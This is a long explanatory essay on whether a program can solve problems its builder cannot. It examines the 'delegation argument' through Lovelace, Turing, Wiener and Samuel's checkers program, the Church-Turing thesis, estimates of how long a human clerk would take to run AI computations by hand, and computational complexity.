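# Can people build an AI that solves problems they cannot solve themselves?

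## What is the argument, and what must be true for it to work?

Superhuman AI means a computer system that does intellectual work better than people do, at one kind of task or at many. Most researchers treat building one as an engineering problem, but some people think the idea contradicts itself. They argue that a program only carries out its maker's instructions, and that the maker could carry out the same instructions. Given time, the maker could solve whatever the program solves, so they conclude that nobody can build a machine smarter than its builder.

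A convenient name for this is the delegation argument, since on this view the builder has only handed work over to a machine. ("Builder" means whoever made the program, and for now that is one person.) The thought is older than the electronic computer: Ada Lovelace published a remark in the same spirit in 1843. People seldom write the argument out in full. Written out, it looks like this:

1. The program solves problem P.
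2. The program does so only by following instructions that its builder gave.
3. The builder could follow the same instructions.
4. So the builder could solve P, given time.
5. X is smarter than Y only if X can solve something that Y could not solve even given time.
6. So the program is not smarter than its builder.

Steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 are premises. Step 4 should follow from steps 1 to 3, and step 6 from steps 4 and 5. P stands for any problem. Establishing steps 1 to 4 for a single problem would show only that the program does not beat its builder on that problem. To reach step 6, the same reasoning has to work for every problem the program solves.

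Factoring a number means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it, as 7 and 13 give 91. Suppose someone wants to factor a 30-digit number that happens to be the product of two 15-digit primes. They cannot do it in their head, so they write a ten-line program that divides the number by 2, then by 3 and every odd number after that, and stops at the first one that leaves no remainder. The program may need about 500 trillion divisions. At a billion a second, it finishes within a week and prints the two primes, which its builder had never seen. According to the delegation argument, the builder could have found them too.

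### Algorithms, programs and training

An algorithm is a recipe that someone can follow without thinking about it. Logicians have a stricter notion, the "effective method", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines by four conditions. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions. If nobody makes a mistake, it gives the result in a finite number of steps. A human being can carry it out, "in practice or in principle", with only paper and pencil. It requires no insight or ingenuity. The search for a divisor meets all four conditions. A child who has learned long division could do it without knowing what a prime number is.

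A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine follows. The ten lines restate the divisor search in a notation that a computer can execute. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that can store any such list in its memory and follow it. This machine can do what any other computing machine does if it is given a description of that machine. It is called a universal computer, and almost every laptop and phone is one, except that its memory is limited.

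In 1936, a "computer" was a person who calculated by rote for a business, a government office or a laboratory, and Turing designed his machines as an idealised picture of that work. Anyone who can read an instruction, write down a symbol and move to the next instruction can also do whatever a universal computer does, one step at a time, as long as they have enough paper and can keep going. Yampolskiy (2017) writes in *The Singularity May Be Near* that some experts think human-level intelligence is special because of this equivalence, which he says requires the person to have infinite resources.

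The builder of the factoring program chose every step in it, whereas people build large language models by training them. Yang (2026), defending a doctoral thesis at Stanford, put the usual procedure on one line of a slide: `ai_system = learning_algorithm(training_signal)`. People write the learning algorithm and gather the signal, which might be a large amount of text or a score for each attempt at a task. The algorithm then adjusts the system's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, a little at a time in whatever direction improves the results. A trained model is still a program, with the weights as part of it, and running it means doing a very long series of simple arithmetic operations. If the builder had instead trained a network on a million numbers and their factors, the builder would never have written down how to factor, and any skill the network picked up would lie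 in weights that no person chose.

That casts some doubt on step 2, where the program only follows instructions that its builder gave. A defender can reply that training is itself an algorithm, and that the builder supplied it. With enough paper, the builder could train the network by hand, weight by weight, and then run it by hand too. If the reply is good, training makes the list of instructions in step 3 enormously longer but doesn't change the structure of the argument.

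### "Only faster, not smarter"

Most people first hear the argument as the slogan that the machine is only faster, not smarter. The factoring program makes this persuasive. Its builder understood the method completely, and a schoolchild could do each division. The computer did a few hundred trillion of them without a break, which few people would consider a sign of genius.

Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room*, a short undated post, comes close to stating the whole argument. It argues that if ordinary computer programs can implement AI, then anyone intelligent enough to emulate the AI program with paper and pencil has intelligence equal in power to any other. This ignores speed, and the post estimates that emulation by hand would probably be a quadrillion times slower. Laforte's *Why Artificial Superintelligence May Be Fundamentally Impossible* makes the popular version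 of the point. It predicts machines that get through a lifetime of research in minutes, but calls them "supercharged general intelligence" rather than superintelligence.

The slogan also has followers among people who build these systems. For the thesis *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), Yang had language models propose changes to a training recipe, ran the proposals automatically and fed the results back to the models. The best recipe raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0 to 69.4 percent, while the best student's recipe in a Stanford graduate class with the same assignment reached 68.8 percent. On a second task, speeding up the training of a small language model, people stayed far ahead. Yang still attributes the gains to quantity making up for inferior quality, and asks whether a created system can surpass its creator, "not merely out-grind them". Yang guesses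 that one day it will.

*For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast* (Mind Matters, 2021) gives the slogan some support with a toy case. Two computers have to solve x + 2 = 5. A supercomputer tries only negative numbers and never finds the answer, while a pocket calculator counts up from 0 and finds it on the fourth try. The author concludes that success depends on whether the search suits the problem, and that this depends on the programmer's skill and knowledge. The factoring program also owes its success partly to its builder, who decided to start at 2 and work upward. If the builder had told it to try only multiples of 10, it would never have found the answer.

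The Technium's *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an essay on the writer Kevin Kelly's website, describes the feeling behind the argument. Puppets can't breathe, statues don't reproduce, and most of what people make falls short of its makers, so a creation that exceeds its creator "seems logically impossible". Others find the idea comforting. Mansfield (1985), in *Editor's Notes*, for a home-computing magazine, remarked that commentators who called computers dumb, able to do only what they are told, did so "with a sense of relief". These reactions don't affect whether the argument is sound, but they may explain why people are content to leave it as a slogan.

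### The steps where words can shift

Nobody is likely to dispute step 1 in the factoring case, because multiplying the two printed numbers confirms that they are the factors. Step 2 is equally clear, since the builder wrote all ten lines. Any problem with the argument lies in steps 3, 4 or 5.

In step 3, the claim that the builder *could* follow the instructions can mean "could in principle" or "could in practice". A person could do 500 trillion long divisions in principle, with no limit on time, paper, patience or accuracy, but no one could in practice. The definition of an effective method allows both meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the truth table, a rote test for whether a formula of elementary logic holds in every case. Anyone could in principle apply it to any formula, but the table doubles in length with each new variable, so the test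 becomes unworkable after a few variables. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) applies the same distinction to people and superintelligent machines. It puts the two in the same class of computing device given infinite time, but not in practice. The Foresight post and the 2019 paper can therefore agree on what a person could compute by hand, in principle and in practice, and still draw opposite conclusions.

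Step 4 moves from following instructions to solving a problem. If a child does the divisions by rote and writes down the two factors, most people would probably say the child has factored the number. It is less clear what to say if the weights of a theorem-proving model replace the ten lines, because a person might do every multiplication correctly and finish with a page of mathematics that they cannot read. The Foresight post takes its title from the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese and answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols. The thought experiment illustrates step 3 well but is an awkward choice for step 4, because Searle's point was that the man still does not understand Chinese.

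Step 5 is close to a definition, and people are free to reject it. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Future Tech*, the programmer Carl Feynman (1997) rejected as "bogus" the old saying that no computer can be cleverer than the person who programmed it. He said he would be in trouble at his salary review if his software were not smarter than he was at the tasks people buy it for. By the standard in step 5, none of that software need be smarter than Feynman. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* points out that a basic calculator is superintelligent if the word simply means exceeding human intelligence. At the other extreme, Laforte requires perfect accuracy without any experiments, which he thinks would take infinite computing power.

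Still, step 5 is not arbitrary. The Foresight Institute post observes that one person will pass many tests that another never will, however long they take. It is natural to call the first person smarter, and to call someone who only finishes sooner quicker, though others use "smarter" for whoever solves more in the time available. But this observation supports the delegation argument less than it seems to. The person who never passes might pass if given a complete program for the other's thinking and a very large stack of paper, and it is unclear whether "given time" includes that kind of help. The question hardly comes up in the factoring case, because the builder already has the program.

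The steps must also assume the same amount of time. If "could" in step 3 means "could in principle", then "given time" in step 4 means unlimited time, and step 5 must allow Y unlimited time as well. Step 6 then follows, but it means only that the program solves nothing its builder could not solve with unlimited time. If step 5 gives Y only a working life, steps 3 and 4 must also yield the answer within a working life. A defender can't assume unlimited time in steps 3 and 4 and then present step 6 as a forecast about machines working alongside people who have deadlines. The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* makes the more general point that all thinking is equivalent "if you ignore time", but that time makes a huge difference in the real world.

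### Two other arguments

People often confuse the delegation argument with the claim that machines cannot think at all, or never at a human level. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) summarises a book in which the philosopher Barry Smith and his co-author Jobst Landgrebe defend a claim of this kind. They argue from the mathematics of complex systems that no one can engineer a machine to rival the cognitive performance of a crow. Yet Smith grants that algorithms can outperform people in confined settings where rules determine everything. The delegation argument commits its defenders to nearly the reverse. Step 1 requires that the machine really does solve the problem, and the six steps allow a machine to equal its builder. But if the argument works, it applies as much to confined settings, such as chess and factoring,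 as to anything else.

The Mind Matters article moves from one argument to the other. It first credits the programmer with the computer's successes, then argues that computers can never match people because no computer can solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program and input whether the program will ever stop. That conclusion also requires that people can solve the halting problem, and the article offers no argument that they can.

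The other related claim is that AI cannot improve itself without end. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a system intelligent enough to rewrite itself would produce a smarter version, which would produce a smarter one still. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, argues that even if people can design a superhuman AI, that AI may not be able to set off such a process. A system might improve itself infinitely many times and gain only a bounded amount, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never gets past 1. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on does. Neither addresses whether an AI can surpass its builder, and Yampolskiy notes that Walsh does not argue that AI will fall short of superhuman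 intelligence. The delegation argument would block Good's process at its first step if it succeeded, but its failure would not settle the disagreement between Walsh and Yampolskiy.

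## Who first said that a machine cannot exceed its maker, and what was the reply?

Turing included a close statement of the delegation argument's conclusion in a list of objections that he drew up in order to answer them. Ada Lovelace is the more obvious candidate, because Turing named an objection after her in 1950, but what she wrote about a century before his list, in 1843, is narrower than the delegation argument.

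### Lovelace's Note G

The English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine, in the 1830s but never built it. He lectured on it in Turin in 1840, and Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, published an account in French two years later. Ada Lovelace translated the account and added seven notes, lettered A to G, that were together three times as long. The translation and notes appeared in 1843 as Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*.

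In the remark that made Note G famous, Lovelace wrote that the engine does not originate anything. It "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform", and it can follow mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate mathematical truths.

This is close to step 2 of the delegation argument, in which the program only follows instructions that its builder gave. Lovelace doesn't claim, as steps 3 and 5 do, that the engine's user could get the same results or must be at least as clever as the engine. In Note A she suggests that the engine might compose intricate music "of any degree of complexity or extent", if someone could express the rules of harmony in a form it could work on. She doesn't require this person to be able to write such music. So a machine that originates nothing, in her sense, might still produce things that its maker could not.

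People often quote Lovelace as saying that a machine can do *only* what we know how to order it to do. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, notes in a footnote that her statement does not contain the word "only". He is right, but the correction matters less than it might seem, because her denial that the engine can originate anything already sets a limit. The words "know how to order" matter more, because a person who orders the engine to calculate a number has to know a method for calculating it but need not know the number.

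Note G accidentally illustrates how a machine can follow its instructions exactly and still produce a wrong number. Most of the note is a table listing the operations the engine would perform to calculate one of the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that mathematicians use in many formulas. The fourth operation has the two quantities in a division the wrong way round, so an engine that followed the table would have got the wrong result. Lovelace had already caught a serious mistake in the algebra that Babbage sent her, but this one, whoever made it, got into print.

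### Turing's pupil

Turing first answered the objection in February 1947, in a London lecture about the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a computer he was designing. The text is in *The Essential Turing* (2004), edited by Jack Copeland. Turing discussed the claim that computers can do only what they are instructed to do. He agreed that a machine that does anything else has made a mistake. He also agreed that people had so far used computers only for jobs they had thought out in detail, but he asked whether computers must always be used that way.

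The ACE would store its instructions as numbers, in the same memory as its data, so a program could do arithmetic on its own instructions. In Turing's example, a program keeps improving a guess *u* until *a* times *u* is very nearly 1. It calculates a quantity that is 0 until the error falls below 2⁻³¹ and then becomes 1, and it adds this quantity to one of its instructions. Adding 1 turns that instruction into a different one, so the program can move on to something else.

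The programmer planned that change. Turing then asked his audience to imagine a program that could keep revising its instructions whenever a good reason arose. After some time, the instructions might have "altered out of all recognition" while the machine still did worthwhile calculations. It might get the results its programmer had wanted by a much more efficient method that the programmer had not foreseen. Turing compared it to a pupil who had learned much from a master and added much more by his own work, and he thought anyone who saw this happen would have to call the machine intelligent.

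Turing was less impressed by a machine that merely wins, and wanted one that could learn from experience. He said it would probably be quite easy to write instructions that would let the ACE beat an average chess player, and the mathematician Claude Shannon had told him of winning games by following rules of thumb. Shannon remarked in 1950 that a chess program might defeat its designer, and in 1952 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby discussed in print whether one could.

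In 1948 Turing wrote a report called "Intelligent Machinery" for the National Physical Laboratory, where he worked. Its director considered the report a "schoolboy's essay", and it wasn't published for twenty years. In it, Turing lists five reasons why people deny that machines could be intelligent. One is that they don't want mankind to have rivals in intellectual power, which he thought was as common among intellectual people as among others, since they "have more to lose". The last is that any intelligence a machine shows is "nothing but a reflection of the intelligence of its creator". This last reason is much closer to the delegation argument than anything in Note G. Turing doesn't attribute it to anyone, perhaps because it was commonly said by then.

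He answered that this is like crediting a teacher with a pupil's discoveries. The teacher would be pleased that the teaching had worked, but would not claim the results unless he had actually passed them on to the pupil. The teacher would have foreseen in broad outline what the pupil might do, but would not have expected to foresee the details.

One objection to the comparison is that a teacher doesn't make the pupil's brain, whereas a programmer writes everything the machine starts with. If the pupil adds something, it may come from talents the teacher didn't provide, and a machine has no such independent source. Turing's own example doesn't answer this objection. He said that people could already produce the effect on a small scale with "paper machines" for chess, each consisting of a set of written rules and a person who carries them out. He reported that playing against one feels like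 pitting one's wits against something alive, but that describes the opponent's impression, and a person still wrote all the rules.

### Surprise, and the working out of consequences

In the 1950 paper, the best known of the three, Turing responds to Lovelace by name. He agrees with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had written that her remark did not rule out machines that learn. On this reading, she was saying, correctly, that nothing she knew about the engine gave her reason to think it could be original. Turing adds that the engine was universal, so if any digital machine can be original, the Analytical Engine could have imitated it, given enough storage and speed and the right program.

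Turing then considers two variants of the objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. He replies that nobody can be certain their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", or the result of following well-known general principles. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. He says this is false: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He admits this is largely because he calculates in a hurry what the machine ought to do, forgets the assumptions he made, and finds out later that he was wrong.

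Turing's surprise is weak evidence about machines. A person who adds up a shopping bill carelessly will also be surprised at the till, which doesn't show that the till is clever. Turing expected critics to say that the surprise reflects no credit on the machine, and he did not argue hard against them. His explanation of the mistake behind the objection is much stronger. He says that philosophers and mathematicians are prone to assume that when a mind takes in a fact, "all consequences of that fact spring into the mind simultaneously with it". This assumption is often useful but false, and people who forget that it is false go on to assume that there is no merit in merely working out consequences from data and general principles.

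The two prime factors of the 30-digit number given to the factoring program are fixed by the number itself, so anyone who has the number already has, in one sense, everything needed to know them. But the builder did not know the factors until the program had run.

Later in the paper, Turing returned to the view that a machine can do only what its maker tells it, and asked what happens if the maker teaches the machine. He estimated that he could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working for about fifty years might write a program able to pass for a human in conversation, if they never had to throw any work away. He proposed instead writing a program like a child's mind, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educating it. The experimenter would teach one such program, see how well it learned, change it and try again.

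Turing writes that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict some of what it will do. An ordinary programmer, by contrast, tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Given the teacher's ignorance, Turing finds it strange to say that machines can do only what we know how to order them to do.

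Turing also described what a more original machine might be like. When a person injects an idea into one of the machines of his day, he wrote, it responds and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. In a large enough atomic pile, however, one neutron from outside can set off a disturbance that keeps growing. Turing suggested that some human minds respond to ideas this way, and asked whether a machine could too. He acknowledged that this was not a convincing argument and called it a recitation "tending to produce belief".

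### A program that beat its programmer

By the end of 1959, Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts) and went on to beat him. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes how such programs work.

No player can examine every possible continuation of a game of checkers, so the program needs a way to judge moves without following them to the end. Its programmer gives it a list of factors that seem to matter, such as the number of pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces can move. Each factor has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts. The program multiplies each factor by its weight, adds up the results to score each legal move, and plays the move with the highest score.

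A program that stops there will always play the same way, so an opponent who finds a trick that works can keep using it. A learning program also keeps a record of past games. From time to time it stops playing to work out which weights would have fitted the games it won rather than those it lost or drew, then resumes with the new weights.

Some invented numbers show what difference this can make. Suppose the program looks at only two factors, its lead in pieces and its lead in mobility (how many more moves it has than its opponent). Move A captures a piece but leaves the program with few moves, while Move B captures nothing but leaves it with more.

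| | Lead in pieces | Lead in mobility | Score with weights 6 and 1 | Score with weights 6 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 1 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Move B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With the first pair of weights, the program takes the piece. If the record shows that it tends to lose when hemmed in, it may raise the weight for mobility from 1 to 2, and it will then play move B. The programmer specified which factors to count and how to revise the weights, but not that an open position is worth more than a captured piece.

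Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs were markedly better at checkers than the person who had programmed them. People who had played against them said the programs showed originality, both in their unexpected tactics and in how they weighted their strategy. But the programs used the same strategy throughout the game, so they were clumsy at finishing off an opponent with only a few pieces left. They also could not add a new factor to the list they had started with.

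The program's win over Samuel matters for the delegation argument because he built the program. The win does not show that it could have beaten a strong player, though later programs for checkers and other games have done so.

### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He used the checkers program in a lecture to a scientific meeting in Chicago in December 1959, and the journal *Science* published the lecture the following May. Wiener argued that machines "can and do transcend" some of their designers' limitations, and that this could make them both effective and dangerous. He was disputing the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, which he thought made people complacent.

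He conceded that people may, in principle, be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build, sooner or later. But that understanding might come long after the machine has finished, and he would not promise it within any given number of years or generations. Someone who could criticise the machine's decisions only after it had acted on them would have no effective control over it. In one of his examples, a machine runs a bottle factory for maximum output. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, he is bankrupt and has a warehouse full of bottles that no one will buy.

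Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960, defending almost word for word the belief that Wiener had attacked. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the main part of the reply. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Its apparent intentions are those of its programmer, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He said that anyone who thinks otherwise believes either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

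Samuel's own program had beaten him, but this doesn't contradict his claim, which is about where the program's moves come from. He wrote the list of factors and the rule for revising their weights. The program applied that rule to the record of games to set the weights, which determined its moves. Samuel still lost because he had not worked out what his rules implied and could not do so during a game. His phrase "subsidiary intentions" covers whatever the machine derives from its instructions, including the skill that beat him.

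So Wiener was right that the program exceeded its designer at checkers, though it did so by following his instructions, as Samuel said. They really disagreed about what to fear. Samuel kept denying that machines have a will of their own, but Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner without one, by doing what he told it to do.

The end of Samuel's reply is harder to defend. Many people believe that human actions are mechanical, meaning they follow from a person's brain and history, but Samuel treats this idea as though it were as absurd as magic. If it is true, then "nothing comes out which has not been put in" applies to people as much as to programs, so it can't be a reason to rank programs below people. Turing had made much the same point ten years earlier with his remark about the seed planted by teaching.

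Samuel did not think that machines would always be less capable than people. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) writes of problems that seem to need human intelligence but "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines". In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) still calls Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession", but he also says that computers will take over many of the tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them. Samuel points out that in 1952 Wiener himself had believed that the danger in machines came only from "our own stupidities and shortcomings", which Samuel thought was still true.

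### Which steps the replies reach

Turing's point about consequences refutes the claim that the builder already knows whatever the machine works out. But the delegation argument doesn't depend on that claim. Step 4 requires only that the builder could solve the problem *given time*, which includes the time needed to work out the consequences of known facts.

The learning machine is a stronger objection to step 2, though a defender can still reply that training is itself an algorithm, which the builder supplied and could carry out by hand. Turing gives that reply some support in the same paper. He admits it may seem paradoxical for a machine's rules to change, since they should describe everything it will ever do, but he answers that the basic rules stay fixed and learning changes only lesser, temporary ones. He compares this to the Constitution of the United States. The comparison with a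 pupil doesn't answer the defender, because it is about who deserves credit for a discovery, and a teacher who deserves no credit for a pupil's theorem may still have been able to prove it.

The force of Wiener's reply depends on what "could" means in step 3. Wiener has shown that the builder may fail if he has to understand the machine in time to act, but has conceded nearly everything a defender of the argument wants if the builder has unlimited time. The checkers match leaves the same question open, because Samuel could have worked out the move the program would choose in his place, and played it, if he had a listing of the program, the record of its games and unlimited time between moves.

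None of Turing, Wiener and Samuel denied that a person could in principle carry out a program's steps. Turing relied on this idea in 1948, when he wrote that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, "subject to strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine".

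## Could the builder carry out the program's steps by hand?

In principle, the builder could carry out the steps by hand, since Turing modelled his machine on a clerk with paper and pencil. He described real computers the same way at the start of his handbook for the Manchester computer, where he explained that they are for any rule-of-thumb process that a person could have done "in a disciplined but unintelligent manner" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

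The clerk doesn't have to finish in one go. In 1936 Turing imagined a clerk who does only one step at each sitting and leaves a note of what to do next. Anyone who finds the note can continue the work.

### What the Church–Turing thesis says about people

Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently proposed what is now called the Church–Turing thesis in the mid-1930s. It says that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method, meaning that it can compute anything a person can calculate by rote. Step 3 of the delegation argument depends on the converse, that a person can calculate by rote anything a machine can compute.

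Yampolskiy states the thesis together with its converse. This does little harm, but the converse is easier to justify. Turing thought that any argument for the thesis itself must ultimately appeal to intuition. The converse is close to trivial, because a program is a list of instructions that a person can follow without insight.

A clerk could carry out the steps of a large language model by hand, as well as those of the ten-line factoring program. The clerk looks up the list of numbers that stands for each token (word fragment) in the prompt. The clerk then multiplies these numbers by the model's weights, adds up the products, applies a few fixed rules to the totals, such as replacing negative numbers with 0, and uses the results in the next round. After perhaps a hundred rounds, the clerk has a score for every token that could come next and writes down the one with the highest score, without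 needing to know what language the text is in.

The thesis covers only what people can do by rote, so it leaves open whether they can do more in other ways. The logician Kurt Gödel complained that Turing had ignored the fact that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing". Step 3 doesn't depend on how that dispute is settled, because it requires only that people can do as much as the program.

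The thesis also doesn't imply that a clerk could match every conceivable machine. Suppose a machine did its first step in one second, its second in half a second, its third in a quarter, and so on, completing infinitely many steps within two seconds. To find out whether a program ever stops, it could write 0 in an answer box, run the program, and change the 0 to 1 if the program stopped. After two seconds the box would hold the right answer. If the program never stops, a clerk following the same steps would never finish, and so could never announce the result. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and the Encyclopedia treats it as an open question whether any physical process goes beyond what a Turing machine can do. The computers that run today's AI don't go beyond it, so this objection doesn't undermine step 3.

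### Working out the time

Suppose the clerk does one operation a second, day and night, and never makes a mistake. A year has about 31.6 million seconds.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to a Stanford University page on computer chess, a chess program usually looks several moves ahead, scores each position it reaches, and chooses the move that leaves it best off if the opponent makes the strongest replies. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in a three-minute move. A clerk doing the same work by hand, at one position a second without stopping, would need 36 billion seconds, or about 1,100 years.

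For each token, a language model with 10¹¹ active weights (the weights it uses for that token) does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. Those 2 × 10¹¹ operations would take the clerk about 6,300 years. If a hard problem takes a billion tokens, counting failed attempts, the clerk would need 6.3 × 10¹² years, which is about 460 times the universe's age of about 13.8 billion years.

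Training the model by hand, as some defenders say the builder could, would take even longer than running it. If training takes 10²⁵ operations, the clerk needs about 3 × 10¹⁷ years, or about 23 million times the age of the universe.

The builder could ask other people for help, so the last column of the table divides each job equally among eight billion people who work without a break and never wait for one another's results.

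| Job | Operations | One clerk | Everyone on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Deep Blue move | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1,100 years | 4.5 seconds |
| One token from the model | 2 × 10¹¹ | 6,300 years | 25 seconds |
| Factoring the 30-digit number | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 16 million years | 17 hours |
| A billion tokens | 2 × 10²⁰ | 6.3 × 10¹² years | 790 years |
| Training the model | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁷ years | 40 million years |

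Even with everyone's help, the builder would die before the last two jobs were finished. And if all of humanity did the work, it would be odd to say that the builder could have done it.

One operation a second is also an optimistic estimate. In a sample conversation in Turing's 1950 paper, the unseen respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. At 30 seconds per operation, a single token would take about 190,000 years.

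The clerk also has to store the weights. Written 500 to a sheet, they fill 200 million sheets, a pile about 20 kilometres high. The clerk has to go through the whole pile for every token.

The clerk would also make mistakes. Even a very careful one who gets one operation in a million wrong would make about 200,000 mistakes in a single token. In the factoring program most mistakes are harmless, because a wrong division hides the answer only if it happens at the one divisor that matters. In a language model the totals from each round go into the next, so the error from a misplaced decimal point can spread. To have an even chance of producing a token without a mistake, the clerk would have to average no more than one mistake in about 290 billion operations.

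The defender has a good answer to this. The clerk can do every operation four times and start it again if the results disagree. If the mistakes are independent, all four results will be wrong at most once in 10²⁴ operations, which is reliable enough for a billion tokens. This makes the job at least four times as long. More time can therefore make up for the clerk's mistakes, as it can for a lack of paper, so step 3 depends on whether time matters.

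### How the cost grows

Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that large enough differences in how long calculations take are more than an engineering question, even if a person could do the calculations in principle. He compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book, and writing down a thousand-digit number with counting up to it.

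Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, *n*. If the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*², the method is polynomial. If *n* is in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ, the method is exponential. Theorists generally call polynomial methods efficient and exponential ones inefficient.

Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² steps. The factoring program's search grows exponentially, taking ten times as long for every two extra digits. In the table below, the clerk does one step or division a second and the computer does a billion divisions a second.

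| Digits | Clerk multiplies | Clerk factors | Computer factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 minutes | 14 hours | under a thousandth of a second |
| 20 | 7 minutes | 160 years | 5 seconds |
| 30 | 15 minutes | 16 million years | 6 days |
| 40 | 27 minutes | 1.6 trillion years | 1,600 years |

The computer also runs out of time, because being a billion times faster than the clerk lets it factor numbers with only 18 more digits in the same time. The same speedup would let it multiply numbers about 30,000 times as long by the school method. This makes the difference between the two tasks one of kind for any person or machine with finite time. When the number of steps grows exponentially, the work exceeds any time limit, whether a working life or the age of the universe, while the problem is still small, and a billion times as much time barely helps.

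Better methods help much more. The fastest factoring method that Aaronson cites takes about 2^(∛n) steps. He still counts this as exponential, but for large numbers it is far faster than trying every divisor.

Aaronson admits that the line between polynomial and exponential is imperfect. A method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential, but in practice it would be much faster than a polynomial method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. He defends the line because, for the methods people actually use, it has usually separated the practical from the impractical.

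Complexity theory gives the defender some support too. The clerk is slower than the computer by a huge factor, but the factor stays about the same as the problem grows, so a polynomial method is polynomial for both of them. More generally, the extended Church–Turing thesis is the conjecture that a Turing machine can do the job of any computing device with at most a polynomial increase in time, though quantum computers may be an exception. A defender can fairly say that the clerk and an ordinary computer are in the same class by the theorists' own standard. But that standard describes how running time grows, and a person with one particular job to finish needs to know the total time, which for training the model is still the time it takes to do 10²⁵ operations.

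### "Time is only a practical limit"

The defender can reply that someone can have the ability to carry out the steps without having the time. Someone who dies halfway through a long multiplication still knew how to multiply. Logicians take the same view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Church–Turing thesis as setting aside "boredom, death, or insufficiency of paper". I think this is the strongest case for step 3, and if ability is understood this way, the step is true.

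Turing gave his clerk unlimited time and paper because he wanted to prove that no clerk could have a method for deciding which formulas follow from the axioms of a standard system of logic. This assumption makes his result stronger, because if even an immortal clerk would fail, so would everyone else. The delegation argument uses the same clerk to show that a person can carry out the program's steps, and the assumption weakens it, since an immortal's success doesn't show that the builder would succeed. When Turing described in 1945 what the ACE would be able to do, he did limit the clerk's paper and time.

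Unlimited time also makes the program unnecessary. Aaronson discusses Gödel's 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann about deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. Anyone can settle this by checking whether each possible string of that length is a valid proof. With two symbols and *n* = 1000 there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, about 10³⁰¹, and Aaronson notes that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer could check them all. But if time doesn't count, any patient person who can check a proof line by line "could" find every proof of that length without building anything or using a program. A defender can accept this, but then step 3 is no longer specific to builders or their instructions.

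Some tasks have to be done within a time limit. In reply to Walsh's claim that speed alone doesn't add intelligence, Yampolskiy points out that an Intel 286, a 1980s processor, is too slow to recognise live speech, but that a faster version could do it. Whether or not speed adds intelligence, a chess player who took 1,100 years over a move would lose on time, so removing the time limit changes the task.

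It also isn't obvious why the builder may use paper but not a computer, a question Aaronson raises in a footnote about what people can calculate. Without any tools, step 3 fails for all but tiny programs, because nobody can keep 10¹¹ weights in their head. But if the builder may use any tool, step 3 means only that they could switch on a computer and run the program. Logicians in the 1930s allowed paper and pencil because they were describing what clerks did. A defender of the argument who wants to allow only the same tools needs a reason that still applies.

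### Programs that need more than paper

Some programs depend on information that a person can't get by calculation alone. A clerk in a closed room can multiply two numbers, but can't measure how strongly a drug binds to a protein. The weights in Samuel's checkers program depended partly on its opponents' moves, so a clerk with Samuel's rules but no record of the games could not have calculated the weights. Similarly, the builder of a language model may write the whole learning algorithm without having read most of the text the model learned from.

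A clerk can carry out some learning programs by hand. In self-play, for example, a program improves by playing against copies of itself. A clerk who knows the game's rules can play both sides and toss a coin whenever the program calls for a random choice.

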